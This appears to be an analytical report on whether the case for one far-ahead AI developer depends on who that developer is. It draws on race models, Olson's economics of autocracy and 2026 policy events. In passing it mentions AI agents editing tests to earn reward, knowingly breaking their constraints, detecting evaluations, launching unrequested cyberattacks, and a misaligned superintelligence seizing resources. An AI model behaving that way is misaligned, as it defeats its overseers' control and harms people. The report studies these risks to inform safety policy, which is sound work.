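# Which parts of the case for a single AI leader depend on who leads

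## The case for a single AI leader and the claims inside it

The case for a single AI leader is the argument that very powerful AI would arrive more safely if one developer were far ahead of all the others. "Very powerful" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful human task more cheaply than people can. "Very powerful" may also mean superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability.

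People who take the idea of a single AI leader seriously disagree about who it should be. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a "Monopoly" strategy, in which one project secures sole control of advanced AI, and a less popular variant led by an international consortium. They prefer deterrence among several powers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund an American AGI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Hastings-Woodhouse works out what safeguards such a government project would need, without endorsing one. Forethought tentatively favors a coalition of democratic countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rejects an American project aimed at military supremacy but concedes that some key decision makers take the plan seriously.

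These proposals share an argument but favor different leaders. Who leads matters little if the benefits come from the lead alone, but if they depend on the leader's character, an argument for one candidate does not support another.

### Misalignment, misuse and power abuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Developers train modern systems partly by rewarding behavior that stands in for what they want, and a capable system may find another way to earn the reward. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may edit the tests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite incident reports from the summer of 2026 on AI agents that knowingly broke the rules constraining them. They also describe a harder problem, which is that many different goals can produce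 the same good behavior in training, so a developer cannot tell from that behavior which goal a system has. They add that frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims could harm people without malice, simply by using up resources they need.

Misuse means that people cause serious harm with an AI system that does what they ask. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a standard example in which someone with an undergraduate science degree gets enough help from a model to make and deploy a biological weapon.

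Power abuse means that the leader uses its AI to dominate, exploit or silence others. For example, a head of government might order AI systems to take over the armed forces and then cancel elections. Companies face a similar problem. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, a developer's internal controls should bind everyone with access, including the chief executive.

These dangers are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A misaligned system fails to do what its developer wants, whereas misuse and power abuse involve a system doing exactly what somebody wants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues, about the AI race in general, that several of the catastrophic risks it lists do not presuppose misalignment, so they remain even if a developer solves alignment. An obedient AI, meaning one that does whatever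 its controller wants, removes misalignment but does not change the controller's intentions.

### Single leaders and singletons

A single leader is a company, state or joint project so far ahead in developing AI that no rival can soon catch up. Its lead is the gap in time or capability between it and its nearest rival. The lead gives it slack, meaning time and resources it can spend on safety before anyone overtakes it. No developer is that far ahead at the end of 2026.

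A single leader differs from a singleton, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and often used in the same discussions. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not develop anything. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code so widely shared and well enforced that it coordinates the whole world.

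Leading in AI is therefore different from controlling a world, as a singleton does. A company might lead by eighteen months and still pay its taxes and obey the courts, and a world republic might come about by treaty without any leading AI developer. A single leader would not automatically have the chief benefit that Bostrom expects from a good singleton, which is the power to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. It would not automatically have all of the drawbacks either. When a state fails today, others may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbors may serve as a model for reform. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would lack these correctives, but some of them still operate around a single leader that has not become a singleton.

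One could turn into the other, though. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how. If alignment is achievable, the first AGI project must decide whose instructions its systems ultimately obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI then improves itself fast enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. It could quickly build an army, disarm other powers and stop them from developing superintelligence. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government starts with much more hard power, can watch the company and can seize it. A state has no such government above it, although other countries could still threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment.

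*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that the first developer of superintelligence would gain such an advantage. It contrasts this with the "extinction doctrine", which holds that nobody would keep control of the superintelligence. How much a single leader could do with its position depends a good deal on which doctrine is right.

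### Six claims

The argument for a single leader contains at least six claims, and people who accept one need not accept the rest.

The most familiar claim is that a single leader is under less pressure to cut safety. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, say that a race can lead developers to invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for installing and testing control methods, and avoid methods that use more computing power or reduce performance. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, suggest that producers in a concentrated market may take better account of accidents and malicious use, since competition pushes producers to release products sooner and study safety less. They weigh this against the usual harms of monopoly, including higher prices and restricted supply. Formal models of racing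 describe the effect more precisely and show that it depends on certain conditions.

Another claim is that having fewer developers lowers the risk that any of them makes a fatal mistake. If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *p* of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 5%, the risk is 5% for one developer and about 23% for five. Real developers use similar methods and may share blind spots, which makes their risks less independent and reduces the benefit of having fewer of them. The formula also applies only if all developers are equally careful, and one reckless leader with a 30% chance of making a fatal mistake is worse than five careful developers with a 5% chance each.

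Another argument for a single leader is that it might be able to pause. Forethought argues that during a rapid climb from AGI to superintelligence, even stopping for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, because safety researchers would then have the dangerous systems to study. Anthropic's policy already ties some restraint to having a lead. The company once committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it dropped this commitment in February 2026 and will now adopt certain stronger protections only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

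A company can stop briefly even without a lead. In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down while strong rivals were close. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the model's release, which chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. Either way, the company gave up weeks. The claim about a single leader is that it could give up much more time without losing its lead.

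Two further claims concern dangerous AI in the wrong hands. The first is that a single leader leaves fewer places from which a model can leak. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that one project means fewer security systems that could fail, and probably more money and government help to defend them. But a single project is also a more valuable target, so it may attract more serious attacks sooner, and a very large one may have so many staff and buildings that it is more exposed than several small ones would be. There is also a technical limit to security. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, quotes the research organization RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

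A related claim is that a single leader can deny attackers permission to use dangerous AI, which is separate from preventing them from stealing it. When several developers offer similar systems, an attacker can go to the one with the weakest safeguards, but has no such alternative if the only developer with the dangerous capability refuses everyone. Forethought adds that a monopoly could ban particularly dangerous uses. Refusal works only until someone else builds a comparable system, so this claim depends on the lead lasting or on the leader acting to keep others behind.

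Hopeful versions of the case also claim that the leader will use the resulting power well. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of favoring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use, if necessary, to stabilize a world close to a catastrophic coordination failure. Amadori and colleagues report that some adherents of the dominance doctrine imagine a coalition of democracies winning the race and then pressing other countries into a non-proliferation agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a plan that avoids violence, leaves adversaries their sovereignty and does not provoke retaliation. She warns that this may be impossible and says that the project should turn to diplomacy if it is.

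### Replacing the leader

One way to test how far each claim depends on who leads is to replace the leader, keep its technology and the size of its lead the same, and see whether the claim still holds. Comparing a cautious company that is two years ahead with a ruthless state that is two months ahead would change both the leader and the size of the lead, so it couldn't show which one made the difference.

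A developer that is twelve months ahead could stop for one month without falling behind, whether a saint or a tyrant runs it, because this follows from the size of the lead. But the claim that the developer will not use its systems to rule its neighbors depends on who runs it, and would be true with the saint in charge but false with the tyrant, even if the lead and the machines were the same.

Most claims, though, mix what a leader can do with what it will do. Writers easily move from "a single leader can pause" to "a single leader will pause when it should" because the two sound alike. This report uses three grades to separate them.

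Some claims are true of any leader, or leader-independent. They rest on the lead itself, as the ability to stop for a month does.

Other claims hold for any leader with modest traits. One is that a leader will stop when its system looks dangerous. The leader doesn't have to be kind to do this, but it needs enough self-interest to care about losing control of the system, enough knowledge to recognize the danger, enough patience to prefer a safe gain later to a risky one now, and enough security in office to expect to still be in power to benefit. A ruler who fears a coup next month may have the first three traits and rush ahead anyway.

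The most demanding claims are true only if the leader is trustworthy, meaning that it would not use its position against others and is competent and constrained enough for them to rely on this. Good intentions are not enough, because others have little basis for relying on a well-meaning leader that nobody can check, even if it is harmless.

A claim belongs to the lowest grade at which it holds, and some claims may not hold at any grade. For example, if the extinction doctrine is right about control, even the best leader could not put superintelligence to good use. By contrast, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. If he is right, much of what matters in the case for a single leader will fall outside the leader-independent grade, because having the lead may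 determine which choices are available, but people still have to make them.

### Safer than what?

Each of these claims, such as "less pressure to cut safety", compares a single leader with some other arrangement, and the size of the benefit, sometimes even its direction, depends on which one. The case for a single leader is stronger against several developers racing without rules than against several developers under good regulation. Forethought argues that regulation could temper racing among western projects, and that competition also drives some races to the top, in which firms examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Compared with that, a single western project might reduce racing only a little, and it might provoke China to speed up. Forethought's best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that centralizing western development would do more harm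 than good because it would concentrate power.

The later note on an international project leans the other way, partly because it considers a different leader and compares it with different alternatives. Forethought names three: a US-only government project, regulated private enterprise and a global project under the United Nations. Compared with regulated private enterprise, the international project's advantages include a better chance of a monopoly and more time to manage misalignment, and its drawbacks include concentrated power and reduced innovation. Compared with a US-only project, the international project looks like protection against dictatorship, because several governments can restrain one another.

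If every developer halted, nobody would be racing to build more powerful systems, and there would be no new ones to steal or misuse. A single leader offers no advantage over such a halt in reducing racing or the number of developers taking risks, so its supporters would have to argue that a halt is unattainable, would break down, or would sacrifice too many benefits. Anthropic contends that a pause by one developer while the rest continue, by contrast, could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

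A claim's grade can also depend on what the single leader is compared with. A single leader may need only ordinary self-interest and a fair grasp of the danger to be safer than a reckless free-for-all. But it may have to be trustworthy to be safer than several careful developers who answer to a competent regulator, because those developers already have some protection against accidents and none of them has unchecked power.

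## Less racing and what any single leader gains from it

Of the six claims, relief from racing is the most likely to hold for any leader, because a developer with no close rival does not need to skip safety tests to stay ahead. Models of AI races by economists and philosophers show how much this relief depends on what a developer gains from speed when no rival is close behind.

### A race in which safety costs speed

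*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI works with probability 0.4 and causes a disaster with probability 0.6.

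A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and call the gap between the best team and the runner-up Δ. The best team always wins, and its safety level *s* is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. To win, the runner-up must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, which means a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.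 If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would undercut it.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The runner-up could win by lowering its own safety level to just below 0.2, but that would be worth no more to it than staying behind, which is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. With the same gap and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. A gap of 0.5 would be enough for full safety at the lower enmity. A gap of 1 is enough at any enmity in the model, because the leader can then take every precaution without falling behind a rival that takes none.

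So a large enough lead brings full safety whoever leads, even though the rivals are still there. With a smaller lead, safety also depends on how much the runner-up fears the leader. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the runner-up's, which measures how badly it wants to stop this particular leader. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can still choose full safety if the runner-up regards the leader's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. If the runner-up regards that victory as equal to a disaster, the leader's safety level drops to 0.4.

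With full information, having more teams also increases the danger, because the best two of many teams tend to be close together. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But having more teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 4, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

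Rivals can also reduce the pressure without any of them pulling ahead. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a pledge by each firm to donate part of its profits to good causes if it wins. The pledge makes losing less bad, which works like lower enmity. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize to causes they mostly like, and so regard the donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.36. But the firms have to trust whoever wins to keep the pledge, because, as Bova and colleagues note, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce it.

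### Taking the rivals away

If only one team remains, there is no runner-up, so there is no gap to divide by enmity. The team wins whatever it does, so its expected payoff equals its safety level, and it chooses a safety level of 1.

This result follows from the model's assumptions that precautions only slow a developer down and that speed is useful only for beating rivals. In the model, a developer without rivals therefore loses nothing by taking precautions. Real precautions also use computing power and staff, postpone revenue, and sometimes make a product less useful, and a lone developer would still face all of these drawbacks.

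Suppose the model is changed so that full safety reduces a lone developer's prize by 80%, and partial safety reduces it proportionally less. The developer's expected payoff at safety level *s* is then *s*(1 − 0.8*s*), which is highest at a safety level of 0.625, so it accepts a 37.5% chance of disaster even without rivals. If full safety reduced the prize by half or less, the same developer would take every precaution. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a lone developer may not choose full safety even though no rival forces it to cut safety. The original model does not separate these two conditions.

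### What the pressure to race consists of

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the pressure to race into parts, so we can ask which of them a single leader removes. It models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. In the main scenario, if the labs go at full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as scenario inputs, not estimates.

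Slowing down helps because it gives safety research more time to build up before each new level of capability. Gan measures this benefit as the value of a month. A value of 1% means one more month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.01, which is about one percentage point of risk when the total hazard is small. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month's value exceeds a hurdle, which is about 8.3% a month for three racing labs.

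Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, since profits are worth less to a lab the later they arrive. Another 0.5 points come from harm to others, because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early.

| Situation in Gan's main scenario | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
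|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest looks dominant partly because of the set-up. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, then makes the contest strong enough to produce that share. The forces also multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Removing the contest first therefore closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it after the harm to others closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed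 is 25% instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

A developer with no rivals would be certain of the prize. A catastrophe would destroy only its own profits, so it would take into account the whole loss that the model includes. With the contest and the harm to others gone, only discounting would remain, and the developer would behave as three labs do under a common rule, taking 69 months and running a 6% risk.

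But that remaining part depends on the leader. The 0.25% a month is the hurdle for an ordinary company that discounts future profits at 3% a year. A ruler who sees about an 8% chance each month of losing power would have a hurdle of roughly 8.3% a month, even with no rivals. In the same model, that ruler would spend half the available computing power on capabilities and run the same 75% risk as three racing labs.

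A single leader usually still has rivals, though distant ones, and in Gan's model a year's lead gives little relief from racing. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Each month it saves is still worth about 2.1% in better odds, down from 2.5% when the labs are level. At a three-year lead, the figure falls to about 0.6%. Getting most of the relief from racing therefore takes a very long lead.

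In the model, slowing down helps only if the leader can use the extra time to learn something from safety research. If the research teaches it nothing, delay has a negative value, because the world spends more months exposed to dangerous systems without getting better at controlling them.

### When two firms hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-maximizing firms might slow down without a government requiring it. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's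 capability at a smaller rate β.

Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. Below a hazard of (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies has them pacing together forever. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the two values, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this middle region runs from 0.5 to 1. Both firms would prefer to pace together there, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that never slows. The firm earns 0.3448 by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it keeps racing.

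Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patience all favor pacing. Secrecy works against it, because a firm whose new systems stay hidden until deployment can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who reveal what firms have built internally.

Under the same payoffs, a lone firm has more to gain from pressing on than either of two firms advancing together. When two firms advance together, each firm's progress reduces the other's profit, so profits grow only at the rate α − β. A lone firm's profit grows at the full rate α. In the simplest version, where the hazard above the threshold is constant, a lone firm paces only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, the upper end of the middle region.

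With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.75, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each of two evenly matched firms and racing together is worth 0.36, so they can hold each other back from racing. For a lone firm, pacing is worth 0.50 and racing 0.57, so it races at a level of risk where two rivals might not.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a lone team is perfectly safe. The results differ because extra capability has no value in the older model once the race is over, whereas here it always brings more profit. A real monopolist would resemble the lone team if it were content to live off its existing products, and the lone firm if it expected each new system to bring in much more money or power. In both cases no rival forces the leader to hurry, and that part of the claim holds for any leader.

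### Pacing the frontier

In the autumn of 2026, the argument about racing moved from models to company policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the AI models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

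His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two would give every developer more time without requiring any of them to be far ahead, so pacing is an alternative to the single-leader proposal for addressing the same problem.

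Anthropic was open about how little it would do alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will host evaluators on its own but wants the rest of pacing to apply across the industry. According to his summary, the company also expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. This is the pressure that the race models describe, and Anthropic felt it while it was a leading developer.

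A month later the company went somewhat further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed its next model by six weeks, mainly to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but less than 6% of a two-year lead.

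Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting in the newsletter post *AI*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Competition probably explains some of the difference, although Anthropic also describes its shorter wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks development should stop and finds the pledge hopelessly small. He compares it to driving through thick fog near a cliff and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

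Gan's results suggest why one company's restraint does so little. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of their computing power they use for capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would result if the rule bound all three.

A voluntary agreement would not necessarily do better. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so Gan finds that it would not slow the race in the model, though it could lower the risk by increasing work on safety. In the model, if every lab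 raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would use some of the added safety to race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

A common rule thus provides most of what a single leader is supposed to provide, but who writes it still matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slows all labs equally leaves them in the same order, so it also protects whoever is ahead. This is a reason to want someone other than the leading company to write the rule, but not a reason to reject it.

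### One attempt or several

Racing affects how careful each developer is, but having more developers could raise the danger even if none of them hurried. In the earlier example, five developers each had an independent 5% risk of making a fatal mistake, so the chance of at least one such mistake was about 23%.

Neither of the race models that vary the number of developers relies on this arithmetic for its main result. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra teams do harm by making the winner less careful. In Gan's main scenario, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so the rise from 53% with two labs to 81% with four comes entirely from faster research. In a variant where each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, the total risk grows with the number of labs even in cases where each of them slows down.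 Less racing and fewer attempts are therefore separate benefits, and a single leader might bring one without the other.

Counting developers is also only a rough way to count attempts. Every new frontier system is another chance for something to go wrong, and a single leader will probably build more than one. If it trains five systems in a row, each with an independent 5% risk of a fatal mistake, it faces the same 23% total risk as five developers that train one each. But a single leader can stop after the first warning sign, while five developers working at the same time may learn of each other's mistakes too late.

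Whether an AI failure becomes a catastrophe may depend on what other AIs exist at the time. *The Polarity Problem* argues that several powerful AIs are safer than one. If several AIs are similarly powerful and one is misaligned, the others may be able to detect it, defend computer networks against it and stop it from seizing resources. If a single leader's AI fails, there is no other system of comparable power to counter it.

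A lone developer with a 5% risk of failure has nobody to contain it, so its risk of catastrophe is also 5%. Five such developers have a 23% risk of at least one failure, and they do better than the lone developer only if the others contain more than about 78% of failures. That would be difficult, because other systems would help little against a failure that does its damage within hours or releases a pathogen. They may help more against a slow attempt to gain control of computers and money, because they would have time to notice it.

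Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of having fewer developers, but they also weaken the case for having several. If all five systems have the same hidden defect, they may fail together and leave no sound system to resist. Several misaligned systems might also cooperate against people, or harm people while fighting each other. The case for several AIs is strongest when their developers work in different ways, which competition does not guarantee.

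A single leader could try to make up for the lack of rivals by building several systems that monitor one another. This would help against accidental defects that affect only one system, but less against a mistake in the leader's own methods or beliefs, which all of its systems would probably inherit. The lack of an independent check is a disadvantage of having any single leader, even a careful and kind one.

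### Slack available and slack spent

Any lead gives the leader some time to slow down, but normally less than the full length of the lead. A leader that is twelve months ahead and pauses for twelve months is no longer ahead. Rivals may also speed up. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm behind runs at full speed until it catches up. The leader also may not know how long its lead is. If rivals keep new systems secret for six months before release, a lead that looks like twelve months could be much shorter.

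A leader with slack may also choose not to spend it on safety. It could use a free year to test its systems and study how they fail, or to train a stronger system, sell more products, or extend its lead to two years. It may be impatient or may not believe in the danger. Anthropic gave up six weeks when it had only months to spare, so a developer with little slack can spend a large part of it on safety, while one with two years to spare could spend none. That second developer would face no more pressure from rivals than a careful leader with the same lead, but its systems would be no safer than if it had been racing.

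## Whether self-interest makes every leader avoid misaligned AI

Self-interest is one reason to expect a leader to spend its slack on safety, since even a tyrant doesn't want an AI that would overthrow him. If self-interest is enough to make any leader careful, supporters of a single leader don't need to find a good one, at least for avoiding misalignment.

The argument has three premises: misalignment would hurt the leader, the leader can reduce the risk, and the leader gains more from caution than he gives up. A self-interested leader takes a precaution if the drop in risk, multiplied by what he would lose in a catastrophe, is greater than what he gives up to take it. Suppose a tyrant cares about no one else, values his position at 1,000, and can lower the chance of a takeover by five percentage points. He will give up as much as 50 to do so, but he will refuse to give up 60 for the same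 reduction, however many other people it would save.

Leaders may also misjudge the risk, but suppose for now that they know it exactly.

### What a takeover would cost the leader

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is against even the likely winner's interests, partly because it makes takeover by a misaligned AGI more likely. Winning gives no protection from such a takeover, because a system powerful enough to let a state dominate its rivals may also be powerful enough to take control from the state that built it.

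Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily destroy people. In Thompson's model, the AI wants only resources and gives no weight to human welfare. Even if it has no rivals and people cannot escape, a patient AI takes only part of what they produce, because taking everything would leave it less to take later. The worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI or flee to a competing one, and the AI cares little about the future.

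This reasoning depends on people producing something the AI wants and cannot get more easily without them. An AI that can do all useful work itself might prefer to have the land and energy that people use. Even if Thompson is right, the leader still has a great deal to lose, because a superintelligence that lives by taxing people has no obvious reason to keep their old ruler in charge. Farmers under a tyrant might find the AI's rule no worse than his, but the tyrant would lose nearly everything he had.

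Timing weakens the premise more than Thompson's argument does. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI catastrophes could happen long after the first AGI is built. A leader with a 5% chance each year of dying or losing power has only a 36% chance of still being in power in twenty years. If a hidden defect takes that long to cause trouble, a successor will probably be the one who has to deal with it.

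### Bandits, kings and a share of the benefit

The economist Mancur Olson worked out how far a selfish ruler will go to protect other people. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes the case that gave him the idea, from China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed heavily, but most people in his territory apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed people and moved on.

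A roving bandit has no reason to leave his victims anything, because he will not be there to benefit from what they produce next year. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he collects more in the long run if he takes only part of their income, leaving them a reason to work, and if he stops other thieves. Olson calls the ruler's stake in the society's output an encompassing interest. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, conclude that it both limits how much an autocrat steals and leads him to pay for public goods, such as peace and order.

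But the autocrat pays for those goods with money he could have kept, and gets back only his share of the benefit. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he keeps spending until the last unit he spends raises national income by three. If he collects a tenth, he stops when the last unit raises it by ten. A ruler with a 10% stake therefore refuses to spend 20 on a measure that saves society 100. He would get back only 10, although society as a whole would gain 80. A ruler with a 20% stake would break even, and one with a 50% stake would gain 30 and go ahead.

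Protection from misaligned AI is a public good of this kind. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates its value to a society whose members both pay for it and benefit from it. American policymakers value an average life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Spending removes only part of the risk, so Jones assumes for a rough calculation that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01%. That justifies spending about 1.8% of GDP. In the full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios, even without counting future generations.

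The calculation Jones calls selfish describes a whole society acting selfishly. If whoever paid for the safety work counted only a tenth of the loss, the same rough calculation would justify spending about 0.18% of GDP. The gap between the benefit to the person deciding and the benefit to everyone remains even if the catastrophe would kill that person. An average American paying alone to remove a 1% risk to everyone would pay $100,000, although the benefit to more than 300 million Americans would exceed $30 trillion. A head of state has far more to lose than an average citizen and would pay much more, but probably still less than the protection is worth to everyone.

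Some kinds of leader have a larger stake in society's prosperity than others. Olson's autocrat benefits from a productive society only through taxes. A democratic majority also earns wages and profits, so it loses more when the economy suffers. Narrow groups have much smaller stakes. Olson observes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has an incentive to keep seeking favors until they cost society about a hundred times what the lobby gains.

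A company that leads in AI may be closer to the lobby than to the autocrat, because its profits reflect only part of what other people stand to lose. In Gan's race model, even a common rule for all labs is based only on the labs' own stakes and leaves out gains to customers and losses to everyone else. A lone developer would also choose the pace that suits its own stake, and the public might well prefer a slower one.

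### Whether to wait another year

How much a leader loses by delaying depends on who the leader is. Suppose a leader could launch a superintelligence today with a 20% chance of catastrophe, or first spend another year on safety research and lower that chance to 15%. The leader cares only about being alive and in power after a successful launch.

Launching now gives the leader an 80% chance of that. Waiting raises the chance of a successful launch to 85%, but the leader must still be alive and in office when it happens. A leader with a 4% chance of dying or losing office during the year has an overall chance of 0.96 × 0.85, or 81.6%, and so waits. At 8%, the chance is 0.92 × 0.85, or 78.2%, and the leader launches. The two options are equally good for the leader at about 5.9%.

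Both leaders know the risk, and a catastrophe would ruin either of them. The second leader launches early because waiting is more dangerous for that leader than the extra risk of not waiting.

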